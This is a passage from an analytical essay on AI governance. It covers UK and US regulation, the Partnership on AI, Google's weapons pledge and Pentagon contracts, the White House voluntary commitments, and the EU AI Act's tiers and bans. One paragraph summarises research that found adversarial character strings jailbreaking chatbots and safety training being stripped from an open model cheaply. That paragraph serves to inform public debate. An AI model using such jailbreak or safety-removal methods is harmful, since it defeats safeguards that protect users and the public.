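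Baroness Lloyd, the minister, replied that AI was a general-purpose technology and that most systems "should be regulated at the point of use" by people who understood the field. In January, the government had asked 19 regulators for plans to support safe innovation with AI. When Harper pressed her on why ministers had changed course, Lloyd repeated the argument about use. That is a fair reason not to have one regulator for hospitals, banks and courts, but it doesn't explain why the government dropped its promise about the most powerful models. Holmes then asked what happens in a field with no competent regulator. Lloyd said that consistency isn't always the first priority, which didn't answer the question.

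Lloyd had a better example in the AI Security Institute. It had tested more than 30 models, and she said that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of what it found. Lord Tarassenko agreed that it was valuable, but warned that a future government could close it overnight because no statute protects it. The institute gives Britain people who examine the models themselves, which sector regulation alone would not have provided, but it relies on developers agreeing to give it access.

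It is hard to say whether British policy has worked better or worse than the American mixture, because most frontier developers are American and a safeguard that California requires probably protects people in Britain too. Lord Black offered one piece of evidence that British regulators can change a large company's behaviour. Google had just announced that it would give publishers more control over how it used their work, after the competition authority imposed binding conditions on its search business. Those conditions rested on a 2024 law about digital markets, which was recent but not specific to AI.

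### The defence today

The associations' position is strongest now as a claim about how to write laws. A rule against unfair outcomes lasts longer than a rule about a technology. Title VII needed no amendment to apply to Workday, whereas a 1966 statute on "electronic brains" would be useless by now. Colorado shows how difficult it is to regulate the technology directly. In 2024 it passed the first broad state law on AI in important decisions, which would have required companies to assess and manage the risk of discrimination. The state delayed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced it before it took effect with a narrower one that relies largely on giving people notice and explanations.

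Compliance also costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $200,000 audit is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $500 million and 20% for a start-up with $1 million. Lord Young argued in the June debate that red tape favours incumbents and would "penalise scrappy upstarts". Privacy law provides evidence for this. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in "GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps" (2022) that the European rules drove about a third of apps off Google's store and halved the arrival of new ones. They did not put a value on the privacy people gained. The argument is much weaker against the frontier laws, because the $500 million threshold exempts start-ups.

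ITI's fear of conflicting state laws has also come partly true, and the Trump administration has made it the basis of federal policy. In December 2025 an executive order set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) notes that the order affected California most, because it had passed more AI rules than any other state. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation could override a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency had no power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

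EPIC has a good point, because an executive order can't repeal a state statute. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (ABC News, 2026) describes states passing more AI laws six months after the order.

The Justice Department's intervention in Colorado poses the most difficulty for the original argument that existing law was enough. The department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI over the state's 2024 law, arguing that a duty to prevent unequal outcomes would force companies to take account of race, sex and religion, and so violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Courts had not ruled on this argument when Colorado replaced the law. If they ever accept it, it could threaten disparate-impact law itself, which SIIA and CCIA had cited as the reason no new law was needed.

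Only Congress could settle the conflict with the states, and it has moved slowly. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Their draft covered laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026).

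The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. It would not affect general law or state rules for companies that use AI. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand and overriding only weaker ones. That would require deciding whether a state that wants incident reports within three days is stricter than one that allows fifteen days but requires an audit.

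## Whether voluntary principles and open research were enough

In 2016 the big developers offered to agree on principles, police themselves, and keep publishing their research in place of new rules. Google argued for self-regulation partly on the grounds that the field was young, and later defenders added that voluntary promises were quicker and more flexible than legislation. Publication was supposed to let outsiders find mistakes and build on the work. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) wrote for DeepMind that AI's promise depended on "public engagement, transparency, and ethical discussion" as well as on good algorithms.

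Self-regulation depends on openness, because outsiders can't hold a company to a principle unless they can find out when it breaks it.

### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google, with its subsidiary DeepMind, announced the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016. In the press release, reproduced in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), they promised to pay for research, recommend best practices and publish the results under an open licence. Half the board would come from outside the companies. The partnership did not intend to lobby governments, but Microsoft's Eric Horvitz expected the partnership's research to help regulators find the specific contexts where rules might be appropriate, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016).

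The Partnership on AI's *Tenets* lists eight principles that members "endeavor to uphold". They include a commitment to open research and a commitment to oppose AI "that would violate international conventions or human rights". The list includes no way to complain about a member and no penalty for breaking a tenet.

Face recognition showed how little the members could agree on. The digital-rights group Access Now wanted to ban its use for mass surveillance. The partnership published an educational guide to the technology but took no position on whether anyone should use it, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*. Access Now left in October 2020, after about a year, writing that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". This was the view of one disappointed member, which also said it had learned from the discussions.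 But the partnership was never likely to recommend a ban, because its members included Amazon, which had been selling face recognition to police.

The Partnership on AI still exists. According to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), companies provided 53% of its revenue and philanthropy the rest, and its partners included Google, Meta, OpenAI and the American Civil Liberties Union. The US standards agency cited its recent report on how developers document their models, and the partnership also advised on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It seems to have helped people writing official rules more than it has checked its own members.

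### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's AI Principles followed a staff revolt over Project Maven, a programme under which the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018 and dozens resigned the next month. By early June, Google had said it would not renew the contract, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018).

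On 7 June Google published seven principles, which it called "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". It also listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

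Google's AI principles were much firmer than anything in its response to OSTP, but they left gaps. Software that picks out vehicles in drone footage is not obviously a weapon, and Google did not define the surveillance norms it cited. It also announced a "willingness to adapt our approach". Nobody outside the company could enforce the principles, so in practice enforcement depended on employees being prepared to resign.

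In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders, who would meet four times that year to discuss hard cases. The council could only give advice. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements about transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

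Google removed its list of forbidden uses on 4 February 2025. In *Responsible AI*, the company said that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and standards bodies now had their own frameworks. It also described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said democracies should lead. Google replaced the old text with three broad tenets and a promise to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The announcement did not mention the removal. Senator Markey's office released a letter complaining that the closest the announcement came to acknowledging it was a vague line about pursuing AI responsibly.

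Google had a serious argument that a pledge by one American company does nothing to restrain the armed forces of China or Russia, and that a democracy may reasonably want good software for its own forces. But much of that was already true when Google made the pledge in 2018.

In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* quotes contract wording that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The contract doesn't define appropriate oversight. Google can't see what the military asks the models to do on those networks, and the government can ask Google to adjust the safety settings.

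Experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said the wording put no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Under the standard of "any lawful purpose", the real limits are those Congress has written into law. The experts also pointed out that American agencies may lawfully buy personal data from brokers and use AI to assemble it into profiles, which comes close to mass surveillance.

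More than 580 employees had asked Google to refuse the deal, but this time the company went ahead. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists staff had used to organise. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, by Alex Turner (turntrout), a researcher who quit over the contract, describes a failed campaign for stronger terms. Turner quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who co-wrote the 2025 announcement, as insisting that "nothing's changed about our principles".

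Google's internal review still had some effect. In February 2026 the company dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but The Next Web cites records seen by Bloomberg that point to an ethics review.

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. As of September, the department expected to have all its classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A company that refuses can keep its own software out of a project, but it rarely stops the project. The military had other suppliers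 in this case, as it did when Google let the Maven contract expire and Palantir took over the work.

### Microsoft asks for a law

Microsoft had already concluded that voluntary principles were not enough for face recognition. In July 2018 its president, Brad Smith, called for government regulation, and in December he proposed what a law should contain. Suppliers would have to let independent testers check their systems for accuracy and bias. A person would have to review any result that could seriously affect someone, and shops using the technology would have to put up notices saying so. Police could use face recognition to follow a particular person in public only with a court order or in an emergency.

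Smith's reason was that if careful companies turn down sales and careless ones don't, the careless ones win the market, which he called a "race to the bottom". Only a law, he argued, could set a minimum standard for everybody. This argument applies to much more than face recognition, and it is hard to reconcile with the hope in 2016 that shared principles would mostly be enough.

Washington, Microsoft's home state, passed a law in March 2020 with several of these elements. It binds state and local agencies, including the police, and requires testing, public reports and usually a warrant for continuous tracking. Its sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for Microsoft. The ACLU opposed the law and wanted a moratorium, since rules for using a technology also make its use legitimate. Microsoft got the kind of law it asked for, but in June 2020 it also said it would not sell face recognition to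 American police departments until there was a national law. Congress has still not passed one.

### How companies kept their promises to the White House

The best measurement of self-regulation covers voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Seven developers signed the eight commitments in July, eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined the following year. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to protect model weights from theft, and to report what their models could and could not do.

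In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence published by the company itself by the end of 2024. Two people separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

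The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, averaged about 74%, and the other ten about 40%.

The results for individual promises are more revealing. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government. Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The worst result was for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this figure as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower one.)

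The scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. A company may guard its weights well but have good reasons not to explain how. The method can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also can't show what companies would have done without the promises.

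Wang and colleagues blamed much of the uncertainty on the White House, which wrote vague commitments and created no system to monitor them. In December 2024, the Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, was still asking Amazon's press office by email what progress the company had made on the commitments.

In a later case, people did notice an apparent lapse, but no authority had the power to decide whether it was one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a thin first safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google replied that it had kept its commitments.

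### From open research to trade secrets

OpenAI was the first well-known developer to hold back a language model on safety grounds. In February 2019 it described GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared people would use the largest one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It then released bigger versions in stages, while outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. Two recent Brown University graduates built and released their own copy in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI published the full model in November, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

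Many researchers called OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model a publicity stunt, and the model did not cause the feared flood of fake news. Still, OpenAI explained what it was withholding and why, shared the model with people who could assess the danger, and ended the restriction when the evidence didn't support it.

OpenAI was much less open about GPT-4 in March 2023. The technical report left out the model's size, the hardware, the training data and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

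A company may withhold details because it fears misuse or because it fears competition, and outsiders can often tell which by looking at whom it still informs. A developer that fears misuse can share details with a regulator or with researchers it trusts, who are unlikely to build a weapon with them. A developer that fears competition has to keep the details from its rivals, and it may also want to keep embarrassing results from customers.

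Some of Google's restrictions look commercial by this test. In 2020 managers told Timnit Gebru, who had studied face-analysis software before joining the company, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. Gebru says Google then fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal vetting and could delay "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Staff said it had blocked one paper that made Gemini look worse than a rival, and another about weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might seem hostile to OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind denied that it suppresses work on security flaws.

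Yet developers still give away open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, usually without seeing the training data. OpenAI released two in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and Google released Gemma 4 in 2026 under a licence that allows almost any use. Both companies keep their most capable models closed.

The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. The Record's "US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen" (November 2026) describes a congressional report that calls the spread of these models through American business a security risk. The software sharing that Google praised in 2016 has continued, but American companies no longer lead it.

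### What outsiders can do with a model

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of odd characters that made a chatbot ignore its safety training. The strings also worked on closed chatbots from OpenAI and Google, and occasionally on Anthropic's. Defenders learned of a serious weakness because the researchers had access to open models, but attackers could have found it the same way. That year another group removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. A company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, though it can close the accounts of customers who misuse one on its own servers.

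A rough calculation shows why many people prefer something between secrecy and full release. Suppose a model has a hidden flaw, and each researcher who studies it has a 10% chance of finding it. If 20 researchers work independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one will find it (1 − 0.9²⁰). Suppose also that one person in 10,000 would use the model to cause a disaster. There is a 0.2% chance that the 20 researchers include such a person, but a 63% chance that a group of 10,000 people who download the model does. Giving access to a few researchers would therefore provide most of the benefit of scrutiny with very little of the risk.

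This makes restricted access look better than it is, because the company usually chooses the researchers and can exclude its critics. It also leaves out the benefits of open models to everyone else, such as a hospital that doesn't want to send its records to a supplier. Full release is the better choice for a weak model that hardly anyone could use to cause a disaster, as GPT-2 turned out to be. The case for openness gets weaker as models become more capable, which nobody needed to consider when Google released its machine-learning toolkit.

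### Promises that became laws

Voluntary promises produced practices that legislators could copy. Developers began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, and two years later California required large developers to have them. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites several people who said such commitments let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. Without such examples, a legislature writing rules in 2023 might have required something useless.

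Governments can also withdraw their rules. President Biden's order of October 2023 made developers report some safety tests, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House outlasted the order, as Wang and colleagues note. But a president has to revoke an order in public and can face opponents in court or at an election, while Google had to do much less to drop its weapons pledge.

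Competition makes companies less likely to keep their promises, even sincere ones. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI said it would do this only if the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, but OpenAI itself would decide whether that condition was met.

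So self-regulation worked best for trying out rules and was a poor replacement for them. California's law deals with part of the problem. A large developer may still rewrite its safety framework, but it must publish any important change and its reasons within 30 days, and the state can fine it for not following the framework. No comparable law covers a company's pledge not to build weapons.

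## Whether some uses should be banned: the European dispute

Google could drop its weapons pledge because no law required the company to keep it. In Europe, officials, companies and campaigners spent those years arguing over red lines, uses of AI that the law would ban whatever safeguards a company offered. The EU now has several red lines in its AI Act, a general law of the kind that the US and UK governments had decided against.

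### A robot that pays its own damages

The first European dispute was about liability. On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament voted, by more than three to one, to ask the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, for rules on who pays when a robot causes harm. Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) listed several schemes to study, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The most controversial was to treat the most advanced robots, in the long run, as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

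Mady Delvaux, the MEP behind the text, compared this status to that of a company, which is a legal person without being human. But a company's shareholders usually lose no more than they put in, and a robot's maker might get the same protection. If a care robot with a €50,000 fund injured someone whose treatment cost €200,000, and only the robot were liable, the victim would have to pay the other €150,000. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics opposed the idea in an open letter, arguing that it was based on an overestimate of what even the best robots could do. The Commission never proposed it, and by October 2020 Parliament itself had decided that AI systems needed no legal personality.

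Parliament had opened its public questionnaire a few days before the vote. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, 96% of respondents wanted international rules as well as European ones, and their main reasons for EU-wide rules were data protection, values, liability and competitiveness. Fewer than 300 people and organisations answered, so the figure is weak evidence of what Europeans in general wanted.

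### Red lines in the expert group

In 2018 the Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* counts 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 with the lobbying associations, half the group. The group also included ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights, and four experts in ethics.

One of the four, the University of Mainz philosopher Thomas Metzinger, published his account, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, as soon as the guidelines came out. He wrote that he and a colleague from the fashion retailer Zalando were assigned to draw up red lines. Their candidates included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. The group's chairman, a former president of Nokia, gently asked him to take out the phrase "non-negotiable". Many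 industry members then insisted on removing "red lines" too, leaving only "critical concerns" in the text. Metzinger called this ethics washing, but he also thought the guidelines were "the best in the world on the subject".

The public draft of December 2018 already used the heading "critical concerns" and listed five: identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, scoring citizens, lethal autonomous weapons, and possible longer-term dangers. The members admitted that they disagreed about how serious these were and asked for the public's views. Much of the softening that Metzinger describes therefore seems to have happened inside the group, before any of the 500 or so comments arrived.

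The final text of April 2019 kept all five concerns but moved them from the first chapter to the end, after examples of how AI could help with climate, health and education. The draft had mentioned conscious machines and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The final version put such possibilities in a footnote, with the comment that many people thought them unrealistic. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who worries about long-term risk, had helped Metzinger with some passages. He reports in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) that the group didn't use them, and he shares Metzinger's disappointment.

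In *AI at the service of society*, a talk to the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) summed up the change as "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more". This is slightly too strong, because the final guidelines still state that some rights, such as human dignity, are "absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise". But they don't specify which uses of AI would violate those rights, which a developer needs to know.

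Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher and another member, welcomed the guidelines as a benchmark for AI in Europe. Access Now, the digital-rights organisation that later left the Partnership on AI, was closer to Metzinger. Its analyst Daniel Leufer recalls in *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* that the organisation had criticised the industry's dominance and pushed for regulation and red lines. Access Now also took money from technology companies, so funding doesn't reliably predict which side a member took.

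Despite industry's weight in the group, the same 52 experts published policy recommendations in June 2019 that asked governments to ban the mass scoring of individuals. The red lines Metzinger lost could not have forbidden anything, since the guidelines were voluntary, but they might have given lawmakers a list to start from.

### What respondents told the Commission in 2020

In January 2020 the news site Euractiv published a leaked draft of the Commission's White Paper, its plan for a law, which raised the possibility of banning face recognition in public places for three to five years. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was open to a temporary ban, while Microsoft's Brad Smith opposed one because the technology can help find missing children. The final White Paper, published a month later, offered only a "broad European debate". *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*,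 an article in Tagesspiegel Background by two ethicists from the expert group, describes disappointment among many of the group's members.

The White Paper mainly proposed compulsory requirements for high-risk AI, leaving the rest mostly alone. A system would usually count as high-risk only if both the sector and the particular use were risky. Hospitals are a risky sector, for example, but software that books appointments there would not qualify.

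The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* breaks down the 1,215 responses. Individuals sent 406, companies and business associations 352, and universities and research institutes 152. Civil society sent 160, of which 129 came from campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations, 22 from trade unions and nine from consumer organisations. Public authorities sent 73, and the other 72 fitted none of these categories.

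Science|Business (2020) reported that 42% of respondents wanted a new framework, 33% thought changes to existing laws could be enough, and only 3% considered current law sufficient. Among business respondents, 54.6% agreed with *limiting* new compulsory requirements to high-risk uses. Science|Business reported this as a slim majority of companies wanting new legislation for high-risk AI, but a company that would have preferred no new requirements at all could also have agreed with the limit.

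The longer position papers show more clearly where the camps parted. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, went through 408 of them for the Commission. (Andrea Renda had also been in the expert group.)

The most frequently disputed use was remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces. At least 19 papers called for a ban in public spaces, seven for a moratorium and 19 for strict safeguards. One of the 34 business papers that discussed it supported a ban. Research institutions made four of the seven calls for a moratorium. In 2020, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, called for a much longer list of bans, including on predictive policing and on software said to read people's emotions when they apply for essential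 services.

**Mandatory assessment.** The US Chamber of Commerce warned that requiring approval before release would be "a significant bottleneck in the development and deployment of AI". Google also preferred self-assessment. More than half of the respondents who gave a view on enforcement favoured self-assessment before release and official checks afterwards, with especially strong support from business associations. Campaigners wanted independent assessors, and so did some car makers, who already need outside approval for new models.

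Renda and colleagues estimated that for an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, meeting the White Paper's five requirements would cost €29,277, or about 17% of the development cost. Many firms would do some of this work anyway, which lowers the extra cost by about 36%, to roughly €18,700. An outside certificate would add between €16,800 and €23,000. The certificate might therefore cost about as much as all the other new work, and a company that could assess itself would avoid most of the certificate's cost.

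Critics of the law later used these figures to predict far higher costs. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Renda's team replied that the estimate ignored the work companies already did and wrongly applied the costs to all AI. The study had assumed that only about 10% of systems would be high-risk.

In at least seven papers, business associations and large companies said existing liability rules were sufficient. Google took much the same view, but hardly anyone else agreed. BEUC, the European consumer association, wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that the company would have to show that its product was not to blame. Normally an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, which is very hard if nobody outside the company can see how the software works.

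### The Act's tiers and prohibitions

In April 2021 the Commission proposed a single law for all sectors. It had considered a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector (the approach American trade associations favoured), and requirements for all AI. It chose requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the others.

Companies accepted the structure but wanted it scaled back. CIPL (2021), a think tank funded by large companies, was "pleased" that the text included several of its recommendations. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), which represents technology firms, called the definition of AI "too wide" and expected high compliance costs. Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) records that those who wanted stricter rules complained about exceptions for public security.

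The fullest academic objection came from a team at the University of Birmingham led by Nathalie Smuha, who had coordinated the expert group's work for the Commission. "How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI" (2021) argued that the bans were too narrow, that developers should not be trusted to assess most high-risk systems themselves, and that people harmed by AI needed a right to redress.

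The final Act, published in July 2024, sorts AI systems into four tiers. The dates in this table include the changes made in 2026.

| Tier | Examples | What the Act requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Social scoring; scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database | Nobody may sell or use it | February 2025 |
| High-risk | Software that sorts job applications or decides on benefits; safety parts of medical devices | Risk management, suitable data, records, human oversight and an assessment before sale | December 2027; August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
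| Transparency risk | Chatbots; deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or its output | August 2026, with some exceptions until December |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | Nothing specific | n/a |

Article 5 contains the prohibitions. The Commission's proposal had four: harmful subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerable groups such as children, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police in public places. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, extended the scoring ban to companies and added four more prohibitions: predicting purely from a profile that someone will commit a crime, collecting face images indiscriminately for recognition databases, inferring emotions at work or school, and using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation. The maximum fine is €35 million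 or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The exceptions are wide, especially for the police. Officers may still use live face recognition to look for missing people, stop an imminent attack or find suspects in certain serious crimes, usually with approval from a court or an independent authority. Using face recognition to search recorded footage is classed as high-risk but is lawful. Parliament had voted in June 2023 for a complete ban on live recognition in public, but national governments rejected it. The ban on inferring emotions has an exception for medical and safety reasons, and doesn't cover shops or border posts.

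In 2020 the Commission asked which use of AI worried people most. The most common written answer was autonomous weapons, with 41 mentions, compared with 34 for biometric identification. The Act exempts military, defence and national-security uses, which governments regard as matters for them to decide. It therefore treats the five concerns in the draft guidelines very differently.

| Concern in the 2018 draft | Treatment in the AI Act |
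|---|---|
| Identifying people without consent | Partly forbidden; otherwise mostly high-risk |
| AI that passes for human | Lawful if people are told |
| Scoring citizens | Forbidden if it leads to unjustified or unrelated harm |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Outside the law |
| Longer-term dangers | Partly covered by rules for the most powerful models |

### General-purpose models

The Commission's proposal classified systems by their intended purpose, so it suited large language models no better than sector-by-sector rules do. Governments began drafting rules for general-purpose AI in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared that November. In the same year, OpenAI told officials that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, according to documents that *Time* magazine obtained.

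ChatGPT's release turned the regulation of general-purpose AI models from a side issue into one of the hardest parts of the AI Act negotiations. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted to leave these models to codes of conduct. They had to accept binding rules, but these were lighter than Parliament had asked for.

The developer of any general-purpose model must now document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

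The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of text fragments it was trained on. With 15 trillion fragments, a model with 70 billion values needs about 6.3 × 10^24 calculations, which is below the threshold, and one with 400 billion needs about 3.6 × 10^25, which is above it. The amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger, so the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

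Under the code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025, developers of the most powerful models should assess the risk of losing control of them. The long-term groups had wanted this risk addressed, but the expert group had confined it to a footnote. OpenAI could also claim some foresight. In 2020 it asked for a permanent European secretariat to measure AI systems and carry out "spot check" activities, and the EU's AI Office, founded in 2024, now supervises OpenAI's own models.

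### Delays and a new ban

The rules for high-risk systems should have started to apply in August 2026. They rely on technical standards that spell out, for example, what adequate human oversight involves. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that the standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

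The EU therefore amended the Act in June 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved the amendment, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council approved it at the end of the month. The amendment postponed the rules for hiring, benefits, credit and similar uses by 16 months, and the rules for AI inside regulated products by a year. It also simplified some obligations for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

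Waiting for the standards is defensible, since companies can't easily comply with undefined requirements. But the delay also leaves more systems permanently outside the law, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. This exemption doesn't cover systems meant for public authorities.

The amendment also did not satisfy people who thought the Act was too strict. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to "overregulation and excessive demand" on high-risk systems and calls the changes, which in this view only delayed the problem, "more cosmetic than real".

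The same amendment added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Fake pornography made with AI had been online for a year when the expert group published its draft, but it was not among the five concerns. Legislators agreed on this ban within months, perhaps because the software has no legitimate users to defend it, whereas face recognition has police forces.

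### What each side lost

The AI Act mostly treats AI as a product that may be faulty, as EU law already treats toys and machinery. The big developers had described the problem in a similar way in 2016. Google had wanted fuller datasets, and the Act requires data for high-risk systems to be representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. But the Commission had used product-safety law for decades and would probably have applied it to AI without Google's advice.

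These good practices became compulsory, although the companies had wanted to rely mainly on existing law, best practice and self-regulation. The new law carries heavy fines and includes rules for general-purpose models, which hardly any respondent had discussed in 2020. The companies did better on details such as the final definition of AI, which is narrower than the one DIGITALEUROPE criticised, and the assessment of stand-alone high-risk systems, most of which developers may assess themselves.

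Self-assessment was probably the campaigners' largest defeat, because the high-risk tier covers far more systems than the bans in Article 5. The tier includes software that helps authorities decide who gets a benefit, as in the Dutch scandal, and its rules won't apply to such software until December 2027. Campaigners did win a requirement that public bodies, and some banks and insurers, assess how such systems would affect fundamental rights before using them.

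Neither side got everything it wanted on liability. The companies had thought the old rules were good enough, but a new product liability law treats software like any other product and lets courts presume a defect when the technology makes one too hard to prove. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. But in 2025 the Commission abandoned a separate AI liability law that would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove their cases. The product law covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone refused a loan by biased software cannot claim under it.

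## Whether AI would assist workers or replace them

Companies were more willing to discuss AI replacing workers than most other risks, partly because officials in London and Washington had asked about it. Most expected AI to help people do their jobs, and thought new jobs would make up for any it removed. The EU's AI Act regulates software that sorts job applicants, but it still allows employers to replace workers with software.

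### What the companies expected

When MPs on the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked in June 2016 whether AI would eliminate jobs, Microsoft's Dave Coplin objected to the question, saying that technology had "never been about humans versus machines". He said personal computers had helped people achieve more than they could alone, and AI could too, if schools taught creativity as well as science. But a few minutes later, he predicted that artificial agents would transform the call-centre industry. He raised the issue of whether customers should know that they weren't talking to a person, but nobody asked what would happen to the staff.

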